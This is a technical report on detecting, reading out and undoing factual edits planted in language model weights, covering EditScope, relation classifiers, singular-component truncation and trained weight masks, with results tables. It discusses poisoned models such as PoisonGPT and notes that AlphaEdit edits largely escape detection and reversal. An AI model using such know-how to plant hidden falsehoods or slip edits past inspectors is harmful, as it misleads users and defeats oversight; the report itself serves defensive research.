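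Testing every layer raises the chance of a false alarm. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of unedited layers would flag at least one layer in about 91 percent of unedited models, if errors were independent. Always flagging only the most extreme layer would still produce a false alarm in every unedited model.

Research on a different kind of weight change suggests how much a trusted base model helps. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested methods for detecting models whose publishers had removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests, usually through a low-rank edit. The test set contained 57 such models and 37 harmless variants, including fine-tunes and merges. A method that compared each model with its base detected 90 percent of the altered models and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the harmless ones. A scan without a base model detected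 only 35 percent of the altered models and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the harmless ones. That scan examined activations instead of weights, so its results do not carry over directly to ROME edits.

An inspector can narrow the search by assuming that the editor kept the default settings. Public editing software specifies a layer for each supported model, such as layer 18 for ROME in GPT-2 XL, and Youssef and colleagues took their Llama 3 settings from one such package, EasyEdit. Testing that layer first avoids most of the false alarms of searching the whole model, but this test would miss an edit to any other layer.

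## Reading the inserted answer out of the edited weights

Once an inspector has identified the edited matrix, the next step is to find the answer the edit inserted. EditScope, the method Youssef and colleagues present in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, produces that answer from the edited matrix. Unlike the classifier in *Has this Fact been Edited?*, it requires neither a list of suspect facts nor a prompt.

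### How EditScope works

A language model normally applies fixed weights to a changing text. In EditScope the text is fixed and the weights of one matrix change, so the edited matrix serves as the input. The training has five steps:

1. Make several hundred practice edits with ROME, each starting from the unedited model. Save the edited matrix and the edited object from each one.
2. Add five new tokens to the model's vocabulary and represent each by a random vector. These five tokens, always in the same order, are the only text the model receives.
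3. Put one of the edited matrices into the model in place of the original, run the model on the five tokens, and compare its next-token prediction with the edited object.
4. Adjust the weights of one chosen layer to make the edited object more probable. If that layer contains the edited matrix, leave the matrix itself alone.
5. Repeat with the other edited matrices until the results on a separate validation set stop improving.

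The inspector then inserts the suspect matrix, runs the same five tokens and takes the model's prediction as the edited object.

The ROME formula helps explain how this can work without the subject's name. For any vector x that enters the edited matrix,

W′x = Wx + (v∗ − Wk∗) · (k∗ᵀC⁻¹x) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The fraction is a single number that equals 1 when x is the subject's key and is near 0 for vectors mostly unrelated to that key. Any x that makes the fraction large enough will bring out the residual, v∗ − Wk∗, which carries the edited object.

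In the three-by-three example, the input (1, 0, 0) gives (3, 0, 0) both before and after the edit, so it doesn't reveal the edit. The input (1, 1, 1) gives (3, 12, 0) instead of (3, 2, 1), and this output contains the whole residual. The same input would also reveal an edit whose key was (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). EditScope's training probably finds vectors like this, which overlap with the keys of many subjects. The model's later layers can then convert the residual into a word, much as they do after the real prompt.

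Youssef and colleagues attribute the method's success mainly to overfitting. They say the edit makes the object so probable that it tends to appear whenever the edited matrix is in the model.

### Accuracy on ROME edits

Youssef and colleagues ran the experiment on CounterFact with five random seeds. They trained on 600 edits from 20 relations and validated on another 100. They tested on 300 further edits from the same relations and on 330 edits from 11 relations that were absent from training.

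On the familiar relations, EditScope produced the correct object for 99.4 percent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 97.6 percent in GPT-J, 96.5 percent in Llama 3 8B and 91.2 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. In an earlier version of the experiment, accuracy on unseen relations was only about two percentage points lower in GPT-J and three points lower in Llama 3.

However, an unseen relation can still have answers that appeared in training. Of the 31 CounterFact relations in the study, five have languages as their objects and at least eight have cities. A random split would usually put some of the language relations in the training set and others in the test set, so the layer had probably been trained on many of the test objects. A test with objects that never occurred in training would be more demanding. If the later layers are mainly responsible for turning the residual into a word, EditScope should pass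 that test too.

Youssef and colleagues trained one layer at a time and got the best results from the edited layer or one of the layers before it. Accuracy fell when they trained later layers, and it fell further with distance from the edited layer. They explain that the earlier layers can adapt the representations of the five tokens to extract the object. In the formula, a layer before the edited matrix can change x, as can the other weights in the edited layer, but a later layer can only use the part of the residual that has already come through.

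The training objective scores a single next token, which suits CounterFact's short objects, such as "Tamil" or "Glasgow". For PoisonGPT, an inspector could expect to recover only the first token of "Yuri Gagarin", which would still be a useful clue.

### Other editing methods

Youssef and colleagues also tested EditScope on three methods that change five or six matrices at once. They inserted all the edited matrices together and trained only the layer just before them. The table gives the average accuracy over three random seeds, in percent.

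| Method | Model | Familiar relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The MEND results show that EditScope does not need the edit to have rank one, since MEND's changes usually have a higher rank. The MEMIT results differ greatly between the two models. Youssef and colleagues used the same training settings for Mistral as for the other models, and they suggest that better settings might improve the 66 percent result on Mistral.

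The method fails almost completely on AlphaEdit. According to the paper, this is because AlphaEdit avoids overfitting to the edited object, so the object is less strongly present in the edited model. AlphaEdit's projection may also contribute, because the edited weights would output some of the residual only if the five tokens produced a vector unlike the keys of preserved facts.

All the edits came from CounterFact, where some objects are common, so a trained layer might get some answers right by guessing the common ones. AlphaEdit's scores of under 3 percent suggest that guessing gains very little, and that the high scores for ROME and MEND come from information in the matrices. They also mean that an editor can hide the inserted answer from EditScope by using AlphaEdit, which is freely available.

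### Predicting the relation

Another, simpler method predicts which relation someone edited, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters. Youssef and colleagues treated each edited matrix as a long list of numbers. They shortened it to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most, and then applied logistic regression. They used 50 matrices per relation for training and 50 others for testing. The table shows the percentage accuracy on ROME edits, averaged over five random choices of relations.

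| Relations to choose from | Random baseline | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 99 | 96 | 92 |
| 5 | 20 | 90 | 92 | 79 |
| 10 | 10 | 85 | 83 | 57 |
| 20 | 5 | 73 | 68 | 33 |
| 30 | 4 | 65 | 57 | 27 |

With 30 relations, the classifier was still right about 18 times as often as the baseline in GPT-2 XL and 7 times as often in Llama 3. But in Llama 3 it chose the wrong relation nearly three times out of four. Youssef and colleagues recommend restricting the choice to relations an attacker is likely to target.

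The classifier did better on a second dataset, built from the knowledge base YAGO. With 15 relations from each dataset, accuracy was 92 percent on YAGO and 76 percent on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, 84 and 73 percent in GPT-J, and 74 and 44 percent in Llama 3. The YAGO relations are more varied, and include the river that a river flows into, the code of an airport and the parent group of a species. Several CounterFact relations resemble one another, such as a person's mother tongue and the language that person uses. The classifier may therefore be recognising the kind of subject or object involved, which would identify the relation only when no other relation shares it.

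### Practice edits need an unedited matrix

Youssef and colleagues describe EditScope as inferring the object solely from the modified weights. The final step does use only those weights, but in their experiments every practice edit started from the unedited model. The earlier version of the paper lists access to the original model among its assumptions. Someone who has only the suspect model can't meet this condition directly.

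The relation classifier has the problem because PCA first subtracts the average of the training examples. The practice matrices are W + ΔWᵢ, so their average is W plus the average practice update. Subtracting this average from the suspect matrix W + ΔW removes W and leaves the planted edit minus the average practice update, which is what the classifier needs.

If the inspector makes the practice edits on top of the suspect matrix, every practice matrix contains the planted edit, and so does their average. Subtracting the average from the suspect matrix therefore removes the planted edit along with W. The remainder depends on the planted edit only through the small effects of the starting matrix on the practice updates, so it gives the classifier almost no information about that edit.

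EditScope might fail in a similar way. If every practice example contained the planted edit, training would reward the model for ignoring it in favour of the practice object. A possible fix is to remove the planted edit approximately, make the practice edits on the cleaned matrix, and then insert the suspect matrix. This is plausible because the other layers are intact, but its accuracy is unknown.

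The remaining requirements are easier to meet. ROME takes about two seconds per edit on GPT-2 XL, so 700 practice edits would take less than half an hour. The inspector also has to use the right editing method and the right layer. Trying several methods takes little compute, but trying all 32 layers of Llama 3 would require 22,400 practice edits and 32 rounds of training. The inspector would then have to decide which of the 32 predicted objects was correct.

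An inspector who has the base model can avoid most of these difficulties. Subtracting the base weights from the edited ones isolates the edit, and Sun and colleagues showed that a list of names is then enough to find the subject. EditScope would still be useful in this case because it recovers the object without a list of prompts.

### From the object to the full fact

EditScope supplies the object but not the subject, and the relation is uncertain. An inspector who reads "Tamil" from the weights does not know whether the falsehood concerns a film, a region or a person. Asking the model for things associated with Tamil would probably not help, since a ROME edit has little effect on prompts that go from object to subject.

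The object limits which relations are possible. Among CounterFact's relations, "Tamil" fits only the five about languages: a person's mother tongue, the language a person uses, the original language of a film or programme, the official language of a place and the language a work is written in. "Goaltender" fits only the relation about playing positions. A city is much less informative, since it could be a birthplace, a place of death, a workplace or a headquarters, among other things. The relation classifier could then choose among the remaining candidates, though it would probably be less accurate on five similar relations than on five random ones.

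Knowing the object also reduces the number of wrong answers the inspector has to consider. Suppose a reference database lists 10,000 subjects for each of the five language relations, and the model answers half of the 50,000 prompts incorrectly. Without the object, any of the 25,000 errors could be the planted one. If the errors were spread evenly over 50 languages, only about 500 would be "Tamil", and the inspector could rank those by the model's confidence. The reduction would be much smaller for "English", which a model is likely to give as a wrong answer far more often.

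A quicker search might exploit the overfitting that Zhang and colleagues measured on other questions about the same subject. An inspector who knows the object could put each candidate name into one or two stock sentences and look for a name that makes "Tamil" unusually likely, without guessing the relation first. "{subject} is a" would be a poor choice of sentence because ROME penalizes changes to the model's predictions there. The same overfitting makes it harder to identify the relation once the subject is found, because several relations may produce the edited object and the strongest response need not come from the one the editor used.

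Any such search works only if the subject is on the list, and a list of names would miss PoisonGPT's subject. In this case an inspector could use judgement instead, because anyone who got "Yuri" from the weights would soon think to ask about space travel.

### Attempts to read a whole change in words

Two other projects train a model to describe a change to its weights in a phrase or a sentence. Both use fine-tuning updates, so they help show how far the approach might extend beyond a single object.

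In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,660 practice changes to a model, each a rank-one LoRA update to many matrices. Each change made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret three-digit code. They trained a LoRA adapter that, when added to a changed model, makes it name the topic. On 100 new changes to the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, the answers scored 4.76 on a five-point scale of similarity to the true topic. Without the adapter, the changed models' answers scored 1.21.

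When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead, the adapters got none of 100 codes right in any of the five models tested. The researchers suggest that a model only has to activate the new behaviour to name its topic, but has to work backwards from the mechanism that recognises the code to find the code. The topic is comparable to the object of a ROME edit and the code to its subject, so training EditScope to output subjects might fail for the same reason. A ROME update does contain information about the subject, so the difficulty would be getting a model to state it.

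The adapters were also highly specialised. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on changes that taught the model a news story, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Both scores are close to that of a model with no adapter, which suggests that practice edits must closely resemble the real one.

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) tried to recover complete facts. They trained a copy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on updates for 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours, using questions that gave no hint of the content. The trained model then produced 100 descriptions of each new update. At least one was correct for 2 percent of the facts and 16 percent of the behaviours. Even those successes would be of limited use to an inspector, who would have to work out which description was right.

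The trained model extracts some information from the updates. With the correct update, each token of the true description was on average about 13 percent more probable than with an update for a different item of the same type. The results are weaker than EditScope's partly because the task is harder, since a full fact contains a subject and a relation as well as an object. Fine-tuning may also make the answer harder to read from the weights than ROME does.

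The Imprint Reader can report that it has found nothing, a feature that would be worth adding to EditScope. Chen and colleagues taught it to do this by including empty updates and random noise in its training. EditScope is trained only on edited matrices, so it will name an object even when the inspector inserts an unedited matrix.

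## Undoing an edit by removing the largest singular components

An inspector who has located the edited matrix can try to undo the edit without knowing which fact it changed. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues do this by deleting the matrix's largest singular components. The method needs no training, base model or list of suspect facts.

### How truncation works

In symbols, the singular value decomposition of the edited matrix is

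W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value, u₁ the output direction that goes with it and v₁ the input direction. The inspector drops the first k terms and puts the sum of the others back into the model. The letter k counts deleted components here, while k∗ is still the key of the edited subject. Youssef and colleagues call the result a bottom-rank approximation. They reason that an edit has to make its object very prominent in the matrix, so the edit should sit among the strongest components and leave the weaker ones nearly untouched.

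The output directions are at right angles to one another, so each component is the only one that writes along its own direction. Deleting k components therefore erases everything the matrix writes along k directions, whatever the input. Let Q stand for that erasure, r∗ for the residual and aᵀ for the row factor of a ROME update. The treated matrix is then

QW′ = QW + (Qr∗)aᵀ.

The first term is the original matrix without its output along the deleted directions. The second term is the part of the edit that remains, which is zero if the residual lies in the span of those directions.

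For the edited subject, W′ maps k∗ to v∗, so the treated matrix maps k∗ to Qv∗, which is the value the editor wanted minus its component along the deleted directions. Even if the deletion removes the whole residual, the matrix maps k∗ only to QWk∗, the original value minus its component along those same directions.

### Removing the edit and restoring the fact

In the three-by-three example, the largest component of the edited matrix is the middle row, and deleting it gives:

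```
    W′                 k = 1

3   0   0            3   0   0
0   2   10     →     0   0   0
0   0   0            0   0   0
```

After truncation, the key (0, 0, 1) no longer produces the edited output (0, 10, 0), but it produces (0, 0, 0) instead of the original (0, 0, 1). Truncation removed only the 10 from the residual (0, 10, −1), and the remaining −1 cancels the original value. Truncation also changed the output for a neighbouring input, (0, 1, 0), which was (0, 2, 0) both before and after the edit and is now zero.

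A weaker edit escapes. Suppose the editor had wanted the value (0, 1, 0) instead of (0, 10, 0). The singular values of the edited matrix would be 3, about 2.24 and 0, and the largest component would be the 3 in the top left corner, which has nothing to do with the edit:

```
    W′                 k = 1

3   0   0            0   0   0
0   2   1      →     0   2   1
0   0   0            0   0   0
```

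The key (0, 0, 1) still gives (0, 1, 0), the planted value. The only change is that (1, 0, 0) now gives zero. Deleting a second component would remove the edit but leave a matrix of zeros.

Removing an edit is therefore different from restoring a fact, and experiments have to measure the two separately. Restoration is more plausible in a real model than in the example because other layers also contribute to the answer. Holmov and colleagues found that the MLPs after the edited layer still process the original fact much as before.

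### How much of an edit the largest components contain

The cosine similarities between the update and the components of the edited matrix show how much truncation should remove. They were very high for the largest component in GPT-2 XL and low in Llama 3. Qwen2.5 followed the same pattern as GPT-J, with lower values.

These similarities compare output directions that are at right angles, so the sum of their squares is the share of the residual's squared length that truncation deletes. The means and standard deviations that Youssef and colleagues report imply that deleting one component removes about 97 percent of the edit in GPT-2 XL and 64 percent in GPT-J. Deleting a second component raises the GPT-J figure to 89 percent. In Llama 3, deleting one component removes only about 10 percent, deleting four removes 62 percent, and deleting 15 removes 78 percent.

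Removing 97 percent of the residual's squared length still leaves about 18 percent of its length. If the residual was much longer than the original value, the remainder could be large compared with that value, as in the toy example.

### Results for ROME edits

Youssef and colleagues tested 310 successful ROME edits, ten from each of 31 CounterFact relations, and deleted between 0 and 15 components. For each model, the table gives reversal accuracy before the slash and editing accuracy after it. Reversal accuracy is the percentage of prompts on which the treated model's next token matched the base model's. Editing accuracy is the percentage on which the treated model still gave the edited object.

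| Components removed (k) | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 1 / 100 | 1 / 100 |
| 1 | 87 / 7 | 32 / 61 | 5 / 95 | 32 / 63 |
| 2 | 88 / 5 | 73 / 7 | 28 / 66 | 52 / 43 |
| 3 | 90 / 3 | 77 / 6 | 45 / 50 | 54 / 40 |
| 5 | 91 / 2 | 77 / 3 | 67 / 20 | 57 / 34 |
| 10 | 94 / 2 | 78 / 3 | 77 / 9 | 63 / 27 |
| 15 | 94 / 1 | 79 / 2 | 80 / 6 | 63 / 25 |

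The best reversal accuracy was 94.5 percent in GPT-2 XL (k = 11), 80.0 percent in GPT-J (k = 14), 80.0 percent in Llama 3 (k = 15) and 62.9 percent in Qwen2.5 (first reached at k = 10). The gains from successive deletions closely follow the similarities. The first deletion accounts for nearly all the gain in GPT-2 XL and the second accounts for the most in GPT-J, while accuracy in Llama 3 rises gradually over about the first five. Llama 3 did best at the largest k tested, so a few more deletions might have helped.

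GPT-J and Qwen2.5 fall short for different reasons. In GPT-J almost every edit disappears, but about 18 percent of the prompts end up with an answer that is neither the edited nor the original one. In Qwen2.5 a quarter of the edits survive. When the edited answer does disappear, the original one returns about 85 percent of the time in Qwen2.5, compared with 82 percent in GPT-J, 86 percent in Llama 3 and 96 percent in GPT-2 XL.

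In one published example, an edit made GPT-2 XL place the headquarters of the Hellenic Army in Glasgow, and truncation restored the answer "Athens, Greece". In another, the base model placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, the edited model placed it in Venezuela, and the truncated model placed it in Mexico. Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series after 13 singular components were removed.

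The best results for r-ROME are within about 1.5 points of ROME's in all four models. On the YAGO facts, the best reversal accuracy was 97 percent in GPT-2 XL, 84 percent in GPT-J and 73 percent in Llama 3.

### Effects on the rest of the model

A treated model could produce the right next token and still assign badly distorted probabilities to all the others. To check for this, Youssef and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities and the treated model's. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

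| Model | Before truncation | After removing 15 components |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6.04 | 0.009 |
| GPT-J | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.99 | 1.53 |

These are means over the same 310 prompts. In GPT-2 XL, the whole distribution is almost back to normal. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the standard deviations (1.8 and 3.2) are at least twice the means. This suggests that the outputs for most prompts were close to the base model's, but those for a minority, probably where the edit survived, were still far from them.

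All of these prompts concern edited facts. To test the effect on other tasks, Youssef and colleagues removed 15 components from edited Llama 3 models and ran them on six language tasks, including sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and the MMLU exam questions. The truncated models scored about the same as the edited ones, and their scores varied less from edit to edit. This shows that truncation did no further harm, but it doesn't compare the truncated models with the base model. The test also covers only k = 15, and some other editing methods require removing far more components.

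### Other methods and large batches

MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND each change five or six matrices, which were all truncated at once with the same k. The table gives the best reversal accuracy in percent, with the corresponding k in brackets. For the two columns with 1,000 edits, Youssef and colleagues excluded failed edits. A dash means they reported no result.

| Method | Model | One edit | 1,000 edits at once | Ten batches of 100 |
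|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 74 (1) | – | – |
| MEND | GPT-J | 71 (1) | – | – |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81 (750) |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | – | 59 (105) | 59 (125) |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 75 (54) | 67 (490) | – |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 55 (33) | 47 (1,065) | 49 (565) |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 81 (475) | 81 (550) | 81 (465) |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 64 (2,162) | 63 (1,065) | 62 (1,165) |

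A MEND edit is almost entirely contained in the top singular component. Removing that component from each edited matrix brought editing accuracy below 1 percent in both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, but removing more components lowered reversal accuracy. In GPT-J, reversal accuracy fell from 71 percent with one component removed to 11 percent with two. In GPT-2 XL, it fell from 74 percent with one removed to 20 percent with three, then recovered to 65 percent with 15. MEND changes the last three layers, where the remaining components may directly influence the next word.

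MEMIT edits to Mistral behave like the weak edit in the toy example. Removing seven components from each matrix left 93 percent of the edits in place. Most of the change came between the eighth and thirtieth removals, which suggests that the first seven components were ordinary ones stronger than the edit.

In the two models with figures for both one edit and 1,000 edits, reversal accuracy for MEMIT was about eight points lower with 1,000. For AlphaEdit, it hardly fell. Applying the edits all at once or in successive batches made little difference.

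### Why AlphaEdit needs so many deletions

AlphaEdit confines its update to input directions that preserved facts barely use. According to Youssef and colleagues, this makes an edit less pronounced, so it no longer appears among the largest singular components. EditScope's failure on AlphaEdit is consistent with this explanation.

If an edit is so inconspicuous that its output direction has no particular relation to the large components, undoing it takes a large k. A Llama 3 matrix has 4,096 components, so the top k contain on average k/4,096 of the direction's squared length, and removing half of the edit takes about 2,048 deletions. The best k for a single AlphaEdit edit was 2,162 in Llama 3, or 53 percent of the components, and 475 out of 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, or 30 percent.

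At that point truncation deletes the stronger half of five matrices rather than isolating the edit, and the original answer probably returns because the rest of the model supplies it. Comparing this result with setting all five matrices to zero would show how much their remaining components contribute to the recovery. The language tasks would also be worth repeating at this k, because harm to unrelated abilities is much more likely than at k = 15.

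The single-edit column has no model tested with both AlphaEdit and MEMIT, so the contrast between the two methods is less certain than it appears there. GPT-2 XL has results for both after ten batches of 100 edits, where MEMIT needed a larger k than AlphaEdit (750 against 465). The number of accumulated edits and the choice of model may matter as much as AlphaEdit's projection.

The best k can also overstate how many deletions are needed, because accuracy may level off long before it peaks. For single MEMIT edits in Mistral, accuracy reached 72 percent at k = 37 and rose by less than three percentage points over the next 17 deletions.

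### A replication with a fixed number of deletions

Jiang and colleagues repeated the operation in September 2026 as a baseline for their own method, which reverses only selected edits. Each model contained 100 edits. They removed 256 components from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 512 from each in four larger models, regardless of the editing method. They tested the models on rewordings of the prompts used for editing, so the results also show whether reversal still works when the wording changes.

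The table shows the percentage of CounterFact prompts on which the model's next token matched the base model's after truncation, with the percentage before truncation in brackets. SimIE is a variant of ROME that accounts for earlier edits when it adds a new one.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95 (21) | 81 (31) | 89 (21) | 84 (31) | 79 (28) |
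| SimIE | 97 (18) | 81 (24) | 85 (26) | 78 (33) | 72 (30) |
| MEMIT | 83 (47) | 40 (35) | 60 (13) | 63 (24) | 61 (21) |
| AlphaEdit | 83 (33) | 40 (36) | 60 (25) | 55 (33) | 51 (26) |

For ROME, the figures for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 are within about a point of the best that Youssef and colleagues found with 11 to 15 deletions. The two experiments used different prompts and numbers of edits, so the comparison is rough, but it is good evidence that the original result was not due to chance. It also suggests that, for ROME edits, k can range from about 15 to several hundred without much effect on reversal.

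The other figures should be read alongside the bracketed ones, because an edited model often agrees with its base model on a reworded prompt before any treatment. This happens when the edit does not carry over to the new wording or when both models continue with the same filler. In GPT-J, truncation raised agreement by only five points for MEMIT and four for AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues had reached 59 percent for MEMIT in the same model by removing about a fifth as many components, so removing 512 may be too many when truncating several layers of GPT-J at once.

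On zsRE, agreement after truncation was at least 97 percent in GPT-J, Llama 2 and Mistral for all four methods. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the zsRE prompts are questions, and a model without instruction tuning may open many of its replies with the same stock words, which would make agreement easy to reach. GPT-2 XL, for instance, continued a question about the continent of Kolobar Nunatak with "The answer is that it is a city in the". In Llama 3, agreement rose from between 3 and 13 percent before truncation to between 44 and 81 percent after it.

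Jiang and colleagues also tested models with 1,000 edits, using the original editing prompts. Before truncation, almost none of the edited models' answers to these prompts matched the base model's. For AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, truncation restored 84 percent of the base model's answers in GPT-2 XL and 55 percent in Llama 3. The GPT-2 XL result, with 256 deletions, is slightly better than the 81 percent that Youssef and colleagues obtained with 465 to 550. MEMIT severely damaged Llama 3, raising its KL divergence from the base model to about 17, but truncation still restored the original next token for 65 percent of the facts.

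Truncation cannot tell one edit from another, so in a model that also contained legitimate corrections it would erase those too.

### Choosing k without the original answers

Youssef and colleagues found the best k for each model by comparing its answers with the base model's. An inspector without the base model cannot do this, so a headline figure that depends on it could be too optimistic.

The problem is minor for ROME edits. Using k = 15 in all four models gives 94, 79, 80 and 63 percent. These are at most about a point below the best figures, which is less than the sampling error of about two points with 310 prompts.

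Choosing k is harder when the inspector does not know which method the editor used. Removing 15 components works well for ROME, but on a MEND edit it does nine points worse than removing one in GPT-2 XL and 16 points worse in GPT-J. It also restores only 43 percent of MEMIT edits in Mistral, and 15 is far below the best k for AlphaEdit. Jiang and colleagues fix k for each model, whatever the editing method, but they do not explain how they chose 256 and 512, and the GPT-J results show that a fixed number can fail.

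No published method appears to choose k from the weights alone. An inspector could delete every component larger than random noise would produce, using a cutoff similar to the one Abro and Tahir apply to fine-tuning differences. But unedited matrices also have components above that cutoff, so this would remove much of the original model, and it would miss any edit too weak to exceed the cutoff.

The choice is easier when the inspector suspects a particular fact. The inspector can ask the model about it, delete components one at a time, and watch for the answer to change and then hold steady, without needing to know the original answer. For ROME edits, the ratios above suggest that the new answer will match the base model's in at least four cases out of five. A changed answer does not prove there was an edit, since deleting components can also change the model's answer about a fact that was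 never edited. In the detection test on unrelated text, removing up to 15 components from an unedited matrix of GPT-J or Llama 3 changed the continuation of at most 37 percent of the passages.

An inspector who has no suspect fact, or doesn't know which layer was edited, has to apply a default setting and cannot tell whether it worked. Truncating every layer as a precaution would compound the damage, and none of these experiments tested it.

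### What next-token scoring leaves out

Reversal accuracy compares a single token, and that token often carries no fact. For the prompt "Tim Tebow plays", the edited answer in Llama 3 was "soccer". The base model continued with "for the New York Mets", and the model after truncation continued with "for the New York Jets". The first word matches, so this counts as a successful reversal. When GPT-2 XL was prompted for the country where the band The Evaporators was created, truncation restored the base model's continuation, "the same name, and", which names no country.

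Such cases are successes in the sense that the planted falsehood is gone and the model behaves as it did before the edit. But a reversal accuracy of 80 percent does not mean that the model now gets 80 percent of the facts right, because the restored answer may be wrong or empty, as it was in the base model.

The score can also be too strict. In one example, where the edited object was "football", the base model output "soccer player" for David Beckham and the treated model output "footballer". Youssef and colleagues note that many treated outputs differ from the originals in wording but are close in meaning.

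Jiang and colleagues tested whether the first token can stand for the whole answer. They forced edited models, without reversing the edits, to begin with the base model's first token, then compared what followed with the base model's output, up to a length of ten tokens. Between 37 and 57 percent of the later tokens matched, although the edited models had chosen that first token themselves in at most 7 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that the first token largely determines the rest. The figures support a weaker claim, since roughly half of the later tokens still differed, so an inspector who cares about a particular fact should read the full answer.

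### Larger models and mixtures of experts

The largest model in either set of experiments has eight billion parameters, and the newest, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024. Youssef and colleagues observe that their approach generally works better on smaller models such as GPT-2 XL. Size probably doesn't fully explain this, because ROME edits are much easier to reverse in Llama 3 than in the slightly smaller Qwen2.5. How far an edit stands out from the matrix's own strong components seems to matter more, and that has to be measured for each model.

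Neither study includes a mixture-of-experts model, a common design for large open-weight models. Each layer of such a model contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An edit to one expert would affect only the tokens that reach it, and the inspector would have to check dozens or hundreds of matrices per layer instead of one. Truncating a single expert might do less harm to unrelated text than truncating a layer's only MLP. But the original answer may be less likely to return if the subject's tokens mainly used the edited expert.

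## One weight mask that undoes many edits

Truncation has to start over with every edited matrix, because the largest components differ from one edit to the next. Holmov and colleagues looked instead for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many edits. They trained a mask, a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix, that marks which weights to keep and which to set to zero. One mask undid most of the edits it was not trained on. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original facts rather than erase them.

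### Training the mask

If M is the mask, the treated matrix is W′ ⊙ M, where ⊙ multiplies the entries in matching positions. In the three-by-three example, a mask with a single zero is enough to remove the edit:

```
    W′               M              W′ ⊙ M

3   0   0        1   1   1        3   0   0
0   2   10   ⊙   1   1   0   =    0   2   0
0   0   0        1   1   1        0   0   0
```

This mask keeps the 2, which truncation deleted along with the 10. But the subject's key still gives (0, 0, 0), as it did after truncation, because a mask can only delete.

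For ROME, Holmov and colleagues made 3,000 separate edits from ten CounterFact relations and saved the edited matrix from each. During training, they swapped these matrices into the model and applied the same mask to all of them, updating only the mask. A choice of 0 or 1 has no gradient, so they trained a number between 0 and 1 for each weight and rounded it with a threshold at the end.

The training loss has three terms. The restoration term compares the masked model's probabilities for the original object o and the edited object o∗:

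L_restore = −[log P(o) − log P(o∗)].

It is negative when the original object is more probable. The sparsity term, L_sparse, is the share of weights that the mask sets to zero. The preservation term, L_KL, is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the base model and those of the masked model, and it penalises masks that flip the answer by wrecking the model. The full loss is

L = β·L_KL + max(0, L_sparse − 0.10) + max(0, L_restore + 3),

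where β is a fixed weight. The second part is zero as long as the mask removes at most 10 percent of the weights. The third is zero once the original object is about 20 times as probable as the edited one. Within those two limits, training only brings the outputs closer to the base model's.

The mask's success on new edits matters most because it means that the edits have something in common. Each ROME update has its own residual and row factor. The mask for GPT-2 XL has about ten million entries, enough to fit 3,000 training edits even if each depended on different weights, but a mask that fit them separately would do little for a new fact. The common element could be the way the model processes any edit, as Holmov and colleagues propose, or it could come from the editing formula, since every row factor contains the same C⁻¹.

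### Results on new edits

The ROME test used 1,700 more edits from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, Holmov and colleagues edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer only, and tested it on a model with 1,000 different edits. They trained a separate mask for each combination of model and editing method. In the table, "prefers original" is the percentage of test edits for which the original object is more probable than the edited one, and "top-1 match" is the reversal accuracy in percent.

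| Method | Model | Weights zeroed (%) | Prefers original | Top-1 match | Perplexity: base / edited / masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 | 17.8 / 44.5 / 25.7 |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 | 9.5 / 9.6 / 10.1 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 | 7.4 / 8.1 / 7.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 | 17.8 / 17.9 / 19.0 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 | 9.5 / 10.8 / 12.5 |
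| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 | 7.4 / 7.7 / 7.7 |

Before masking, the edited models ranked the original object above the new one in at most 7 percent of cases, and their top token matched the base model's in at most 14 percent.

A perfect reversal would score below 100 percent on preference, because base models sometimes prefer the false answer. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that unedited GPT-J preferred the false object for 21 percent of a similar set of facts, and unedited Llama 3 8B did for 9 percent. The top-1 match is therefore the better measure of whether the old behaviour has returned.

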